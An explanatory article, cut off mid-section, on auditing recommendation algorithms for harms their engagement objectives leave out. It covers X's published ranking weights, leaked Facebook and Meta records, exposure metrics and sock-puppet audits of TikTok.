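# Auditing recommendation algorithms for harms their objective leaves out

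## How a recommender can harm people its objective does not count

A recommender is a system that selects and orders content for each user. Recommenders build the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, suggest films on Netflix and songs on Spotify, and fill the home pages of online shops. They exist because people have far more material in front of them than time to look at it. People therefore mostly see what is at the top of a feed. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, its users were missing 70% of what was in their feeds.

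The order in which a recommender shows posts can do harm. A company cannot directly measure whether a post was good for the person who saw it, let alone for anyone else, so it ranks posts by things it can count, such as clicks and watch time. Some harms don't show up in those counts. Auditing a recommender for such harms means looking for them in a system that people already use.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

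Most large recommenders share a similar design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes. The paper's contributors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. The platform first moderates content by removing items that break its rules. The remaining items then go through four steps.

1. The system gathers candidates. A fast, rough filter cuts a pool of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user.
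2. Machine-learned models predict, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching.
3. A formula combines those predictions into one number, the ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by it.
4. A last pass changes the order by comparing items with one another, for instance so that one author does not fill the whole screen.

The second step, in Narayanan's account, depends on how similar users responded to similar posts. The evidence for this is mostly past behaviour. Some of it consists of explicit signals, or deliberate instructions and ratings, such as a like or a press of "Not interested". Far more consists of implicit signals, which are behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as watching to the end or skipping. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record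 of over half a million videos watched or skipped, far more responses than anyone would give in surveys. YouTube's researchers said in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches instead of thumbs up and down because completed watches were orders of magnitude more numerous.

In its simplest general form, the formula in the third step is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

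Here u is the user, i is the item, and a runs over the actions that the models predict. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on seeing that item, and wₐ is the weight, a number that the company chooses to set how much the action counts. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. X describes the final score of its For You feed as a weighted combination of the same kind. Weights can also count against an item. Twitter, as X then was, gave heavy weight to the chance that a user would react with something like "not interested in this tweet", as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

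Real formulas have further terms, such as the credibility of a source or the likelihood that a post is spam. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and former industry staff, describes recommenders in which a neural network produces the score directly, with no visible sum. The company's choices still shape the score, because engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and the network learns to predict that value.

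### What the score stands in for

A recommender maximises a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers or the users want. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps a healthier public debate. Narayanan argues that none of these goals helps much in choosing a post for one person at one moment, because no one can trace the long-run effect of so small a choice. Engagement, the user's moment-to-moment reaction, can guide that choice because it can be measured for each post.

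Proxies become worse measures of what they stand for over time, especially once people know about them. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Creators responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and the company switched to ranking by expected watch time. Stray and colleagues relate this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once consequential decisions depend on it. They compare it to teachers beginning to teach to the test.

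An invented example shows how harm can escape the formula altogether. Suppose a neighbourhood app gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a reshare 10. Two posts compete for the top of a feed. One tells how a lost dog got home. The other accuses a local shopkeeper, by name and wrongly, of theft. The models predict the same response to both: a 10% chance of a like, 4% of a comment and 2% of a reshare. Each post therefore scores

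(1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.50.

The predictions may be perfectly accurate. The shopkeeper's loss of trade is simply not among the things that the app adds up.

If the company notices the problem and subtracts a penalty for harm, the penalty can still be too small to matter. Suppose it rates the accusation's harm at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives harm a weight of 0.05. The post's score falls by 0.04, to 0.46. If the chance of a comment were one percentage point higher, the post would gain 0.05 and rank above the dog post again.

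In early 2021, according to Narayanan, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model that classified posts as good or bad for the world. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

### Who falls outside

People are outside the objective if the ranking affects them but the score has no term for their interests or gives them too little weight. They fall into four groups, and the user can belong to one of them.

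Viewers can click on things that go against their own considered interests. Moehring and colleagues repeat an earlier study's example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips despite trying to eat better. The host takes the empty bowl as a sign to refill it. Lost sleep is the clearest harm. Adolescents often report using social media late at night and losing track of the time, and there is solid evidence that heavy use cuts into sleep. It is less certain whether engagement-based ranking specifically causes this, and the working group calls for more research. There is more direct evidence that ranking can differ from what users prefer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

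An average can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users. If a change to a feed raises satisfaction by 0.1 points for 990 users and lowers it by 5 points for the other 10, the average rises by about 0.05 points, and a company that looks only at the average will keep the change. The ten might be people with eating disorders whose feeds have filled with dieting videos. Stray and colleagues use that case to ask whether a platform that can infer the disorder may, or even must, refuse to show videos that the person has asked for. In several experiments that Moehring and colleagues review, researchers posing as minors opened accounts and kept engaging with harmful content, and the platforms then recommended substantially more of it. The working group therefore proposes that platforms measure and publish harms to at-risk groups separately.

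Some third parties don't use the platform at all. Stray and colleagues cite Myanmar, where the military spread hate speech and disinformation against the Rohingya minority on social media. How much ranking contributed to that spread is a separate question, but a targeted person without an account produces no signal for a formula to weigh. Creators are third parties too. Narayanan notes that if one piece is 10% more engaging than another, the gap can compound until it has a hundred times the reach, and a change in the formula can end a creator's livelihood overnight. A language community could lose in a similar way, even if no individual post is harmful. If bilingual users respond a little more often to posts in the larger language, posts in the smaller one rank lower, fewer people write them, and speakers who know only that language find less to read.

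Some harms fall on the public as a whole and are more than the sum of bad experiences. Stray and colleagues point to evidence that false claims about COVID-19 lowered vaccination rates and so helped the virus spread, presumably also among people who never saw the claims. They add that no one had directly studied what personalised recommendations contributed. Such harms are also hard to detect with A/B tests, the method companies trust most. In an A/B test, a company gives a random share of users a new version of the feed and compares them with everyone else. The comparison depends on each user's behaviour being independent of the others'. If a ranking change damages an election, the damage affects both groups, and the test may show no difference between them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include public harms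 of this kind.

### Bad objective, bad prediction or failed moderation

A harmful feed can result from poor predictions, failed moderation or a flawed objective. For example, a teenager might keep getting videos about sadness. If she skips them and they keep coming, the models are predicting her behaviour badly. If one of the videos encourages self-harm, which the platform's rules forbid, moderation has failed. But if every video is within the rules, she watches each to the end as the models predicted, and she feels worse week by week, the fault is in the objective, which counts her watching but leaves out how she feels. Better predictions would only make that feed more effective at keeping her watching.

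Each fault needs its own audit. To find prediction errors, an auditor compares predicted with actual behaviour, group by group. These errors are common and mostly harmless. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with little more than 5% even on TikTok. To audit moderation, an auditor checks a sample of posts against the platform's own rules and counts how many people saw the violations. To audit the objective, an auditor has to keep looking for harm even after the other two audits find no problems, using a measure of harm that does not come from the ranking score.

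Ranking and moderation overlap in practice. Many platforms estimate how likely a post is to be hate speech and push it down the feed without removing it. A proxy can be right for most users and wrong for some. Stray and colleagues give the example of using time spent on an article to measure how much readers liked it. If older people read more slowly, this measure overstates how much they liked the article, even if the model predicts reading time accurately.

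Stricter moderation does not reliably fix a bad objective. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line on what it allowed, people engaged more with posts as they came close to that line, even posts they later said they disliked. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues dispute that description because ranking by engagement gives creators a reason to make such posts. Under either explanation, moving the line leaves a new set of posts just inside it that attract more engagement.

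*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the recommender filters out every harmful item, but a user may still ignore the recommendations and find harmful material elsewhere. The recommender maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ sets how much harm counts. As long as the user's tastes stay fixed, the penalty does not change the best policy, whatever the value of λ. Harm can occur only when the user ignores the recommendations, so the list most likely to get a click is also the safest.

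If tastes move towards whatever the user last chose, a harmless item that resembles harmful ones can draw the user closer to the harmful ones. A recommender that treats tastes as fixed will keep showing that item because it gets clicks. The researchers also tested policies that allow for this drift, on simulated users built from real film ratings, and these did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. These results come from a model and don't show how often real feeds behave this way. Still, an auditor who finds a harm penalty in the code and no forbidden content in the feed has not yet ruled out harm.

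### Ways of looking

Auditors have a few basic methods. Most of the definitions here follow the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a guide for regulators.

- Code inspection: auditors read the ranking code, or a plain-language description of it, to learn what the system maximises.
- Scraping: auditors write a program that clicks or scrolls through a platform and saves what appears.
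- Sock puppet accounts: scripts imitate users, and auditors record what the platform shows to those accounts.
- Data donation: real users give researchers their own platform records, by downloading them or through a browser extension.
- Survey: auditors ask people what they saw, whether they wanted it and how it affected them.
- Experiment: a company or a research team assigns people at random to different versions of a feed and compares what happens to them.

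None of these is easy to apply to a recommender. AlgorithmWatch points out in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) that no one can run exactly the same test twice, because the output depends on the user's past activity and on other users' reactions.

Auditors also differ over what to examine, and the false accusation against the shopkeeper illustrates the four main views. Some would start with the formula and the company's records, checking whether any term represents the shopkeeper and, if none does, whether anyone inside the company noticed. Others would measure what the feed shows by counting how many people received the accusation and how many would have seen it in a feed sorted by time. A third group would test the controls by pressing "Not interested" and watching whether similar posts come back. A fourth would ask the neighbours whether they had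 wanted to see the post and ask the shopkeeper what it did to the business.

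## The case for inspecting the ranking formula and the company's records

If a recommender does harm because its objective leaves someone out, the most direct audit is to read the objective. An auditor lists the terms in the ranking score, checks whose behaviour each one measures and looks up its weight. If no term depends on the person harmed, the auditor has found the fault before counting any posts, and the finding covers every feed that the formula ranks. The auditor can then use the company's records to establish whether staff noticed the harm, what they tried and why they kept or dropped the remedy.

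The weights are also worth inspecting because the company chooses them. Narayanan argued in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a recommender's configuration, meaning the signals it takes in and how the company defines engagement, is an essential part of transparency. A company could publish this configuration without releasing any code. An auditor who has the formula can also change one weight, recompute the scores and see which posts change position.

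On most platforms no outsider can try this. X is the main exception.

### What X has published

Twitter released part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan called it the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The formula was not in the code itself, because staff adjusted the weights so often that they stored them separately, and the company had to publish them separately too. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a developer's guide by ernests, gives the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

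X published the code of a new system in January 2026, and Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops*. The system's core is Phoenix, a neural network adapted from the Grok-1 language model. In the notes to its update of 15 May, X listed 15 actions that Phoenix predicts. Eleven, such as liking, replying, sharing and following the author, count in a post's favour. The other four count against it: pressing "Not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

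The May release listed the actions without their weights. According to helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the weights were in a settings file that X had left out. Even without them, a reader could have seen an important gap in the list. All 15 actions are things the viewer might do, and none measures what happens to a person the post is about.

X added the weights in a release on 13 August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* put the release at 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) listed the main values in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and following the author 4. A reply, a quotation and a private message containing the post have weights of 5 each, and copying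 the post's link to share it elsewhere has a weight of 20. A block has a weight of −31.2, "Not interested" −43.2, a mute −58.8 and a report −234.

Two other accounts match these figures. Social Media Today gives the same four negative weights, rounded to whole numbers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author traced the code with the help of AI, gives the same ratios of replies and copied links to likes. It puts the total number of predictions at about sixty.

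Comparing the 2023 and 2026 weights is already a small audit. A reply was worth 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and is worth 10 times as much now. The 2023 formula apparently had no term for time spent on a post, which Narayanan welcomed because people stare at things they would never share or endorse. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each second the viewer is predicted to spend on a post, so a predicted 20 seconds adds 0.08, while a 10% chance of a like adds only 0.05. According to the walk-through, the model may rescale its predictions before they enter the sum, so this arithmetic on the published weights does not measure their effect in live feeds.

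### Two posts under X's weights

Suppose X's system scores two posts for the same viewer. Post A is a joke that some people find tasteless, and Post B attacks someone the viewer dislikes. The probabilities below are invented, the weights are X's, and the sum leaves out every other action for brevity.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
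| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.0005 | −0.022 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0005 | −0.117 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | −0.053 | | 0.305 |

Post A has a negative total. X's system squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but ranks them below every post whose total was not negative. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that each feed request starts with a few thousand candidates, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 appear, so the viewer will almost certainly never see Post A.

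Post B scores well because the viewer enjoys it, or at least wants to argue about it. If a stranger wrote it, X multiplies its score by 0.75, which still leaves about 0.23. The post may badly harm the person it attacks, but that harm does not change its score.

The target of an attack can block the author or report the post, but doing so barely affects how the formula ranks the post. Blocking removes the author's posts only from her own feed. Reporting mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave like her, according to the comments in X's code that Antipov describes. X also counts a refusal, such as a report, in its ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a report from someone who followed a friend's link probably doesn't have the same effect. X has a good reason for this rule, which stops groups from passing a link around and reporting the post together, but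 it also discounts a report from a victim who was never shown the post in her feed. Her report may still lead X's moderators to act, because moderation is separate from ranking.

The ranking score has no term for the person a post attacks, so moderation is where her interests could count. X labels posts for problems including abuse, hate speech and impersonation, and some labels keep a post out of strangers' recommendations while followers can still see it. X published the rules for how it treats labeled posts. According to Business Standard, it withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying people could use the details to evade them. An auditor can therefore confirm that the score has no term for the person attacked, but cannot check how well moderation protects her.

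The reply term has since become a public example of the problem. 404 Media's *X’s algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reported on a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X put engagement above everything else in building the For You feed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied on 18 August that this was no longer true. In the post that Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait and that X had known people's angry replies were bringing them more of it. He said X had dealt with this in July by giving the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts.

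Hutchinson (2026) had reported that change in July in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, and the published code lets readers check Bier's description. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original. This raises the reply weight to 20, which is four times its normal value, not fifteen times.

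The effect on Post B depends on who wrote it. If the author is a mutual follower, the reply term grows from 0.30 to 1.20 and the total from 0.305 to about 1.21. A friend's holiday photo with a 1% chance of a reply gains only 0.15 from the same change. In general, strangers' attacks fall relative to friends' posts, which is consistent with Bier's claim that people see less ragebait. But an attack by a friend gains more than most friends' posts. Bier said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer was not convinced and said their own feed suggested otherwise.

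### How a refusal enters the score

The negative weights look large enough to protect viewers from posts they don't want. Whether they do depends on how often people press the button. The model predicts presses, and many people who dislike a post simply scroll past it. Averaged over an audience, the penalty for "Not interested" is

penalty = 43.2 × (share of viewers who object) × (share of objectors who press).

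Suppose that 10% of viewers object to a post. If 1 in 50 of those who object presses the button, the chance that any given viewer presses it is 0.002 and the penalty is 0.086. If 1 in 5 presses it, the chance is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.86. The second penalty is ten times as large, even though the same share of viewers objects.

Post A gained 0.15 from likes and replies. About 1 in 29 objectors would have to press "Not interested" for those presses alone to cancel that gain. If fewer do, a post that a tenth of its audience objects to can still have a net gain. Even a perfect prediction of presses would leave out objections that people don't register.

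With personalisation, the penalty differs between viewers. If the model can predict exactly who will object, then in the first case it gives each objector a 0.02 chance of pressing the button and everyone else none. The penalty for objectors is then 0.86, enough to push the post far down their feeds, while other people still see it. That would be good for viewers but wouldn't help a person the post attacks, since the post would go to exactly the people who don't mind the attack. Experiments on the button itself are needed to show whether pressing it changes a real feed.

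People also misunderstood the reporting weight. They divided its size, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. The weights apply to one viewer's predicted actions, not to the likes and reports a post has already received.

Reports need a large weight because they are rare. Antipov relays X's statement that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. If it is exactly a thousand times lower and the chance of a like is p, the like term is 0.5p and the report term is −234 × p/1,000, or −0.234p. At typical rates, then, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

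Post A is atypical because its chance of a like is only 200 times its chance of a report. At X's ratio of a thousand to one, the report penalty would fall from 0.117 to 0.023 and the post's total would rise to about 0.04. Post B has exactly that ratio, so the report weight, the heaviest in the formula, hardly affects its total.

Past reports still matter indirectly, because the model learns from them and they can prompt moderation. The weights alone therefore can't settle whether an organised reporting campaign would work, although they do rule out the idea that each report cancels out 468 likes.

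### What company records add

An auditor can see from X's formula that replies earn points, but not which kinds of post attract them. Companies can find that out with A/B tests. Their records may also contain surveys that no outsider has run. The best-known examples of such records come from Facebook.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would reorganise its feed around "meaningful social interactions", saying this would help people connect with friends and family. The new measure gave comments and reshares far more weight than likes. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported on its effects from leaked internal documents in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. Facebook's researchers had found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One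 party in Poland told the company that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

Such a record can link a ranking formula to harm that arises from how people respond to it. Readers of Polish politics got angrier posts partly because party staff had learned what the ranking rewarded. An auditor with only the 2018 weights might have guessed this, but the documents show that Facebook staff knew about it and proposed remedies. One was to stop boosting posts that were predicted to be reshared widely. Facebook did this for civic and health content, but according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if doing so would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. The company thus gave its proxy objective priority over reducing a known harm.

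Facebook's angry-face reaction gives clearer evidence about the effect of a single weight. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on the same leak, reported that starting in 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times as much as a like. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not fall. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing that a particular weight spread harmful posts and that the company could remove it without losing user activity.

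Surveys can record how users feel, which counts of posts don't measure. Reuters reported in October 2025 on an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. Researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how they felt about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what it had shown them. Material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers noted that they could not tell whether Instagram had made some of these teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad had sought the material out. In either case, Instagram showed more of this material to the teenagers most likely to be harmed by it.

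Lawsuits have revealed further records. US school districts are suing Meta and other platforms over harm to young users. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a filing that quotes documents the districts obtained from Meta. Some concern Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Meta's apps. Those who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then ended the work and withheld the result. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the filing relied on cherry-picked quotations.

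Project Mercury compared using Facebook with not using it, so the difference could come from the ranking, notifications, friends' posts in any order, or the time people got back. The filing also contains an allegation that is more relevant to ranking. Based on their reading of the documents, the plaintiffs allege that Meta recognised that optimising for teenagers' engagement led it to show them more harmful content, and carried on. Meta disputes their account.

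Records can also reveal the goals behind a formula. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, according to Reuters, a lawyer for a young woman suing Meta showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out to raise the time people spent on the company's apps by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach. Public explanations are unlikely to include such targets. Meta's *Ranking and content*, for instance, describes a system that uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting.

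These records are limited as evidence because outside auditors don't choose which ones become public. A whistleblower copies what she thinks matters, and a plaintiff's lawyer quotes what helps the case. If a company never studied a harm, it has no study to leak, so the absence of one is little evidence that the company didn't cause the harm. Regular access would require legal powers that most auditors lack.

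### What the code cannot settle

People can misread code even when it is genuine. After the 2023 release, some readers mistook settings from Twitter's search software for the weights of the main feed, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. The claim about 468 likes was a similar mistake three years later. Other researchers can correct such errors by checking the same files.

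Missing models and data are a more serious obstacle. The reply chances of 2% and 6% in the worked example are assumptions, and the formula doesn't show whether attacks really attract three times as many replies as tasteless jokes. Phoenix learns such differences from X's records of what people did. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned whether publishing part of the code would bring clarity, since the role of the Grok model in choosing posts remained unclear. Writing about the 2023 release, Narayanan had argued more broadly that two different algorithms trained on the same data tend to behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

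The August release partly met this objection. X supplied the code for training Phoenix, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the launch. But the data X published with it is synthetic. Researchers can use it to confirm that the system works as X describes, but to find out what X shows a 15-year-old in Leeds, they would need the model trained on real users. Narayanan argued in 2023 that a platform generally can't release such a model without exposing those users' private behaviour.

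Raising a post's score doesn't necessarily increase its audience by the same proportion. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, and many people assumed that their reach increased by the same factor. Narayanan pointed out that the real increase could be smaller or larger, because each extra view produces reactions that change later rankings. Only Twitter could know the real increase, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

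The settings in the repository may also differ from those in use. Some of X's settings for promoting new authors vary between experimental groups, so two users can get different rankings on the same day. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a complete alternative scoring method that compares each post with the others in its batch. X has written and tested this method but switched it off. Another inactive setting would multiply the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.00001 for brand-new users, almost removing those posts from their feeds. An auditor can read these options but can't tell from the code alone when X turns one on.

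Even accurate weights go out of date. Twitter released a weights file in 2023 and had already updated it once when Narayanan wrote about it soon afterward. In October 2026, about two months after X published its current weights, Musk announced models that would better predict how long people spend on a post and whether they finish reading it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a shift away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain. Better predictions of reading time could change the order of a feed even if X left every weight unchanged.

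## The case for measuring what the feed shows

An auditor who wants to know what X shows a 15-year-old in Leeds can open an account with that age and location, scroll, and record what appears. Supporters of this approach argue that a ranking formula harms people only through the posts it shows users. For example, if neighbours stop going to a shop because they saw an accusation against the shopkeeper, the weight the app gave to comments makes no difference to the shopkeeper.

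A record of the feed reflects everything that shaped it: the weights, the trained model, moderation, the settings in force that day and what creators chose to upload. The auditor doesn't need to know how these parts fit together or get the company's consent. Auditors can collect records with sock puppet accounts or have real users donate their own, although how well sock puppets imitate people is disputed. The result may also favour the company, since a formula that looks dangerous on paper can still produce a harmless feed.

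### Five measures of exposure

Suppose an auditor records 20 posts in a row from a teenager's feed and finds six dieting videos, at positions 9, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18. The auditor can measure five different things about such a record.

- Share: the number of harmful posts divided by the number of posts, or s = h / n. Here it is 6/20, or 30%.
- Amplification: the share under the recommender divided by the share in a baseline feed, or A = s(recommender) / s(baseline). If a feed in time order would have contained two dieting videos in 20, A is 30% / 10% = 3. A different baseline would give a different answer.
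- Longest run: the largest number of similar posts in a row. Here it is 3, at positions 14 to 16.
- Items before narrowing: the smallest t for which at least m of the last w posts are on one topic. With m = 4 and w = 10, the feed narrows at post 15, because posts 6 to 15 include four dieting videos.
- Distribution across users: D(c) = (number of users whose share is at least c) / (number of users). An auditor needs many people's feeds to calculate it.

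If the six videos came at even intervals, the share would still be 30% but the longest run would be one video. A vulnerable viewer may find three dieting videos in a row harder to ignore than three spread over an evening.

The distribution matters because average exposure can hide a badly affected few, just as average satisfaction can. Suppose harmful posts make up 0.5% of the feed for 98% of users and 75.5% for the other 2%. The mean is

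(0.98 × 0.5%) + (0.02 × 75.5%) = 0.49% + 1.51% = 2%.

The mean would be the same if every user's share were 2%. But on this platform, if everyone scrolls equally far, one user in fifty receives about three quarters of all the harm. A regulator would learn far more from D(50%), which is 2%, than from the mean.

A small sample can miss the heavily exposed group. If 30 randomly chosen users donate their records, there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none belongs to the group. An auditor needs 149 donors to bring that chance below 5%. The auditor can instead create a sock puppet account that behaves like a member of the group. This reveals what the recommender shows such a user, but not how many such users there are.

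### A TikTok audit step by step

AI-Auditology, a project at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, has automated most of this work. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), its researchers Pecher, Tuna and colleagues tested whether TikTok steers people towards contested subjects and towards one side of them. Their main experiment used 32 accounts.

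1. Persona: the team gave each account a gender, an age between 18 and 24 and a US location. It assigned eight accounts to each of four topics (flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics), with four accounts on each side.
2. Seeding: each account searched for its topic and then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its side. The team waited a day for TikTok to respond.
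3. Viewing rule: for up to about an hour a day over 15 days, the account scrolled through TikTok's For You page. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its topic and side. It did the same with cooking videos, the neutral comparison, and skipped everything else after a second or two.
4. Recording: the software saved each video's link, title and description and what the account did with it.
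5. Labelling: GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, read each video's description and a transcript of its speech, then classified its topic and side. These labels decided what the account did next and also supplied the results.
6. Comparison: the researchers added up the videos in half-hour blocks for accounts with the same interest and tracked how the proportions changed.

Over the 15 days, the eight climate accounts together received 6 climate videos, the vaccination accounts 126 on their topic, and the flat-earth accounts 735. The US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos, or about 43 per account per day. Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds for every topic except politics, where they stayed at about a quarter of the feed.

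Another 32 accounts first watched 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on their assigned contested topic. Cooking dominated their feeds almost at once, and watching 25 more videos on the contested topic after three days barely changed this.

The viewing rule explains part of this pattern. The accounts liked every cooking video they saw, which would lead TikTok to recommend more, and cooking is also popular. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because vaccination and US politics have hashtags of similar popularity and the feeds treated them very differently. The study can't show what the feed would have recommended to an account that engaged only with vaccine videos.

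Counting the videos on a topic also doesn't show how many are harmful, since a climate video may explain the science or deny it. The accounts that had started with anti-vaccine videos saw about two videos on vaccination, for or against, in 15 days. This is evidence that showing an interest in vaccine misinformation is not enough to fill a TikTok feed with it. But the accounts that had started with videos claiming the earth is flat mostly got more of them.

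In politics, accounts mostly received videos from the side they had started with. In January 2026, the team also ran four accounts that liked both sides equally, and these received mainly left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. The researchers caution that this could reflect the news at the time.

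### Steering a feed on purpose

An auditor can also test how easily a user can reach harmful content. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns which interactions push a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic and mood. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and repeats those that earn the most reward.

The program gives every video two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely it matches the topic and one for how negative it is. It can then skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost the video, and it receives a reward based on the next video that TikTok shows:

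R = 1 − d / √2

Here d is the distance between the new video's two scores and the target's, and √2 is the largest distance possible. If the target is (1, 1) and the next video scores (0.8, 0.6), d is about 0.45 and the reward about 0.68. The program then updates its estimate of how well that action works:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated reward for taking action a on a video with scores s, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated reward for any action on the next video. α controls how far one result moves the estimate, and γ controls how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, α is 0.1 and the old estimate was 0.50, a reward of 0.68 raises the estimate to 0.518.

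Le and colleagues used a fixed rule for their live tests on TikTok instead of this learning process, which would have needed thousands of videos for each topic, at roughly eight hours per thousand. TikTok's bot detection also sometimes stopped their accounts from watching more. Under the fixed rule, the program liked a video if a classifier was confident enough that it matched the target, and otherwise skipped it. The program did this for at least 100 videos, until it had liked four of the last ten. It then skipped another 50 to test whether the feed changed back.

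The researchers compared each account with a control that only scrolled. The account seeking pets received about three times as many matching videos as the control, and the one seeking sports about twice as many. An account that liked sad videos on any subject received no more of them than the control. But the account seeking sad videos about mental health met the stopping rule at video 125, when it had received twice as many matching videos as the control. By the end, it had received three times as many. Its feed included videos on self-harm, depression and body image.

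This shows that likes alone can build such a feed within a few hours of viewing. The size of the effect is less certain, because each experiment used a single account. An ordinary feed can also meet the stopping rule by chance. If 15% of its posts match the target, any ten posts have about a 5% chance of including at least four matches, and the chance that at least one of ten separate blocks of ten will do so is about 40%. To treat the number of items shown before narrowing as evidence, an auditor should apply the same rule to several control accounts.

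### Choosing what to count

In Kyrgyzstan, many parents fear that YouTube is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit prompted by that fear. In earlier research, members of the team spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in the capital, Bishkek. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. The families then helped shape the audit's questions, and the audit measured the language of YouTube's recommendations.

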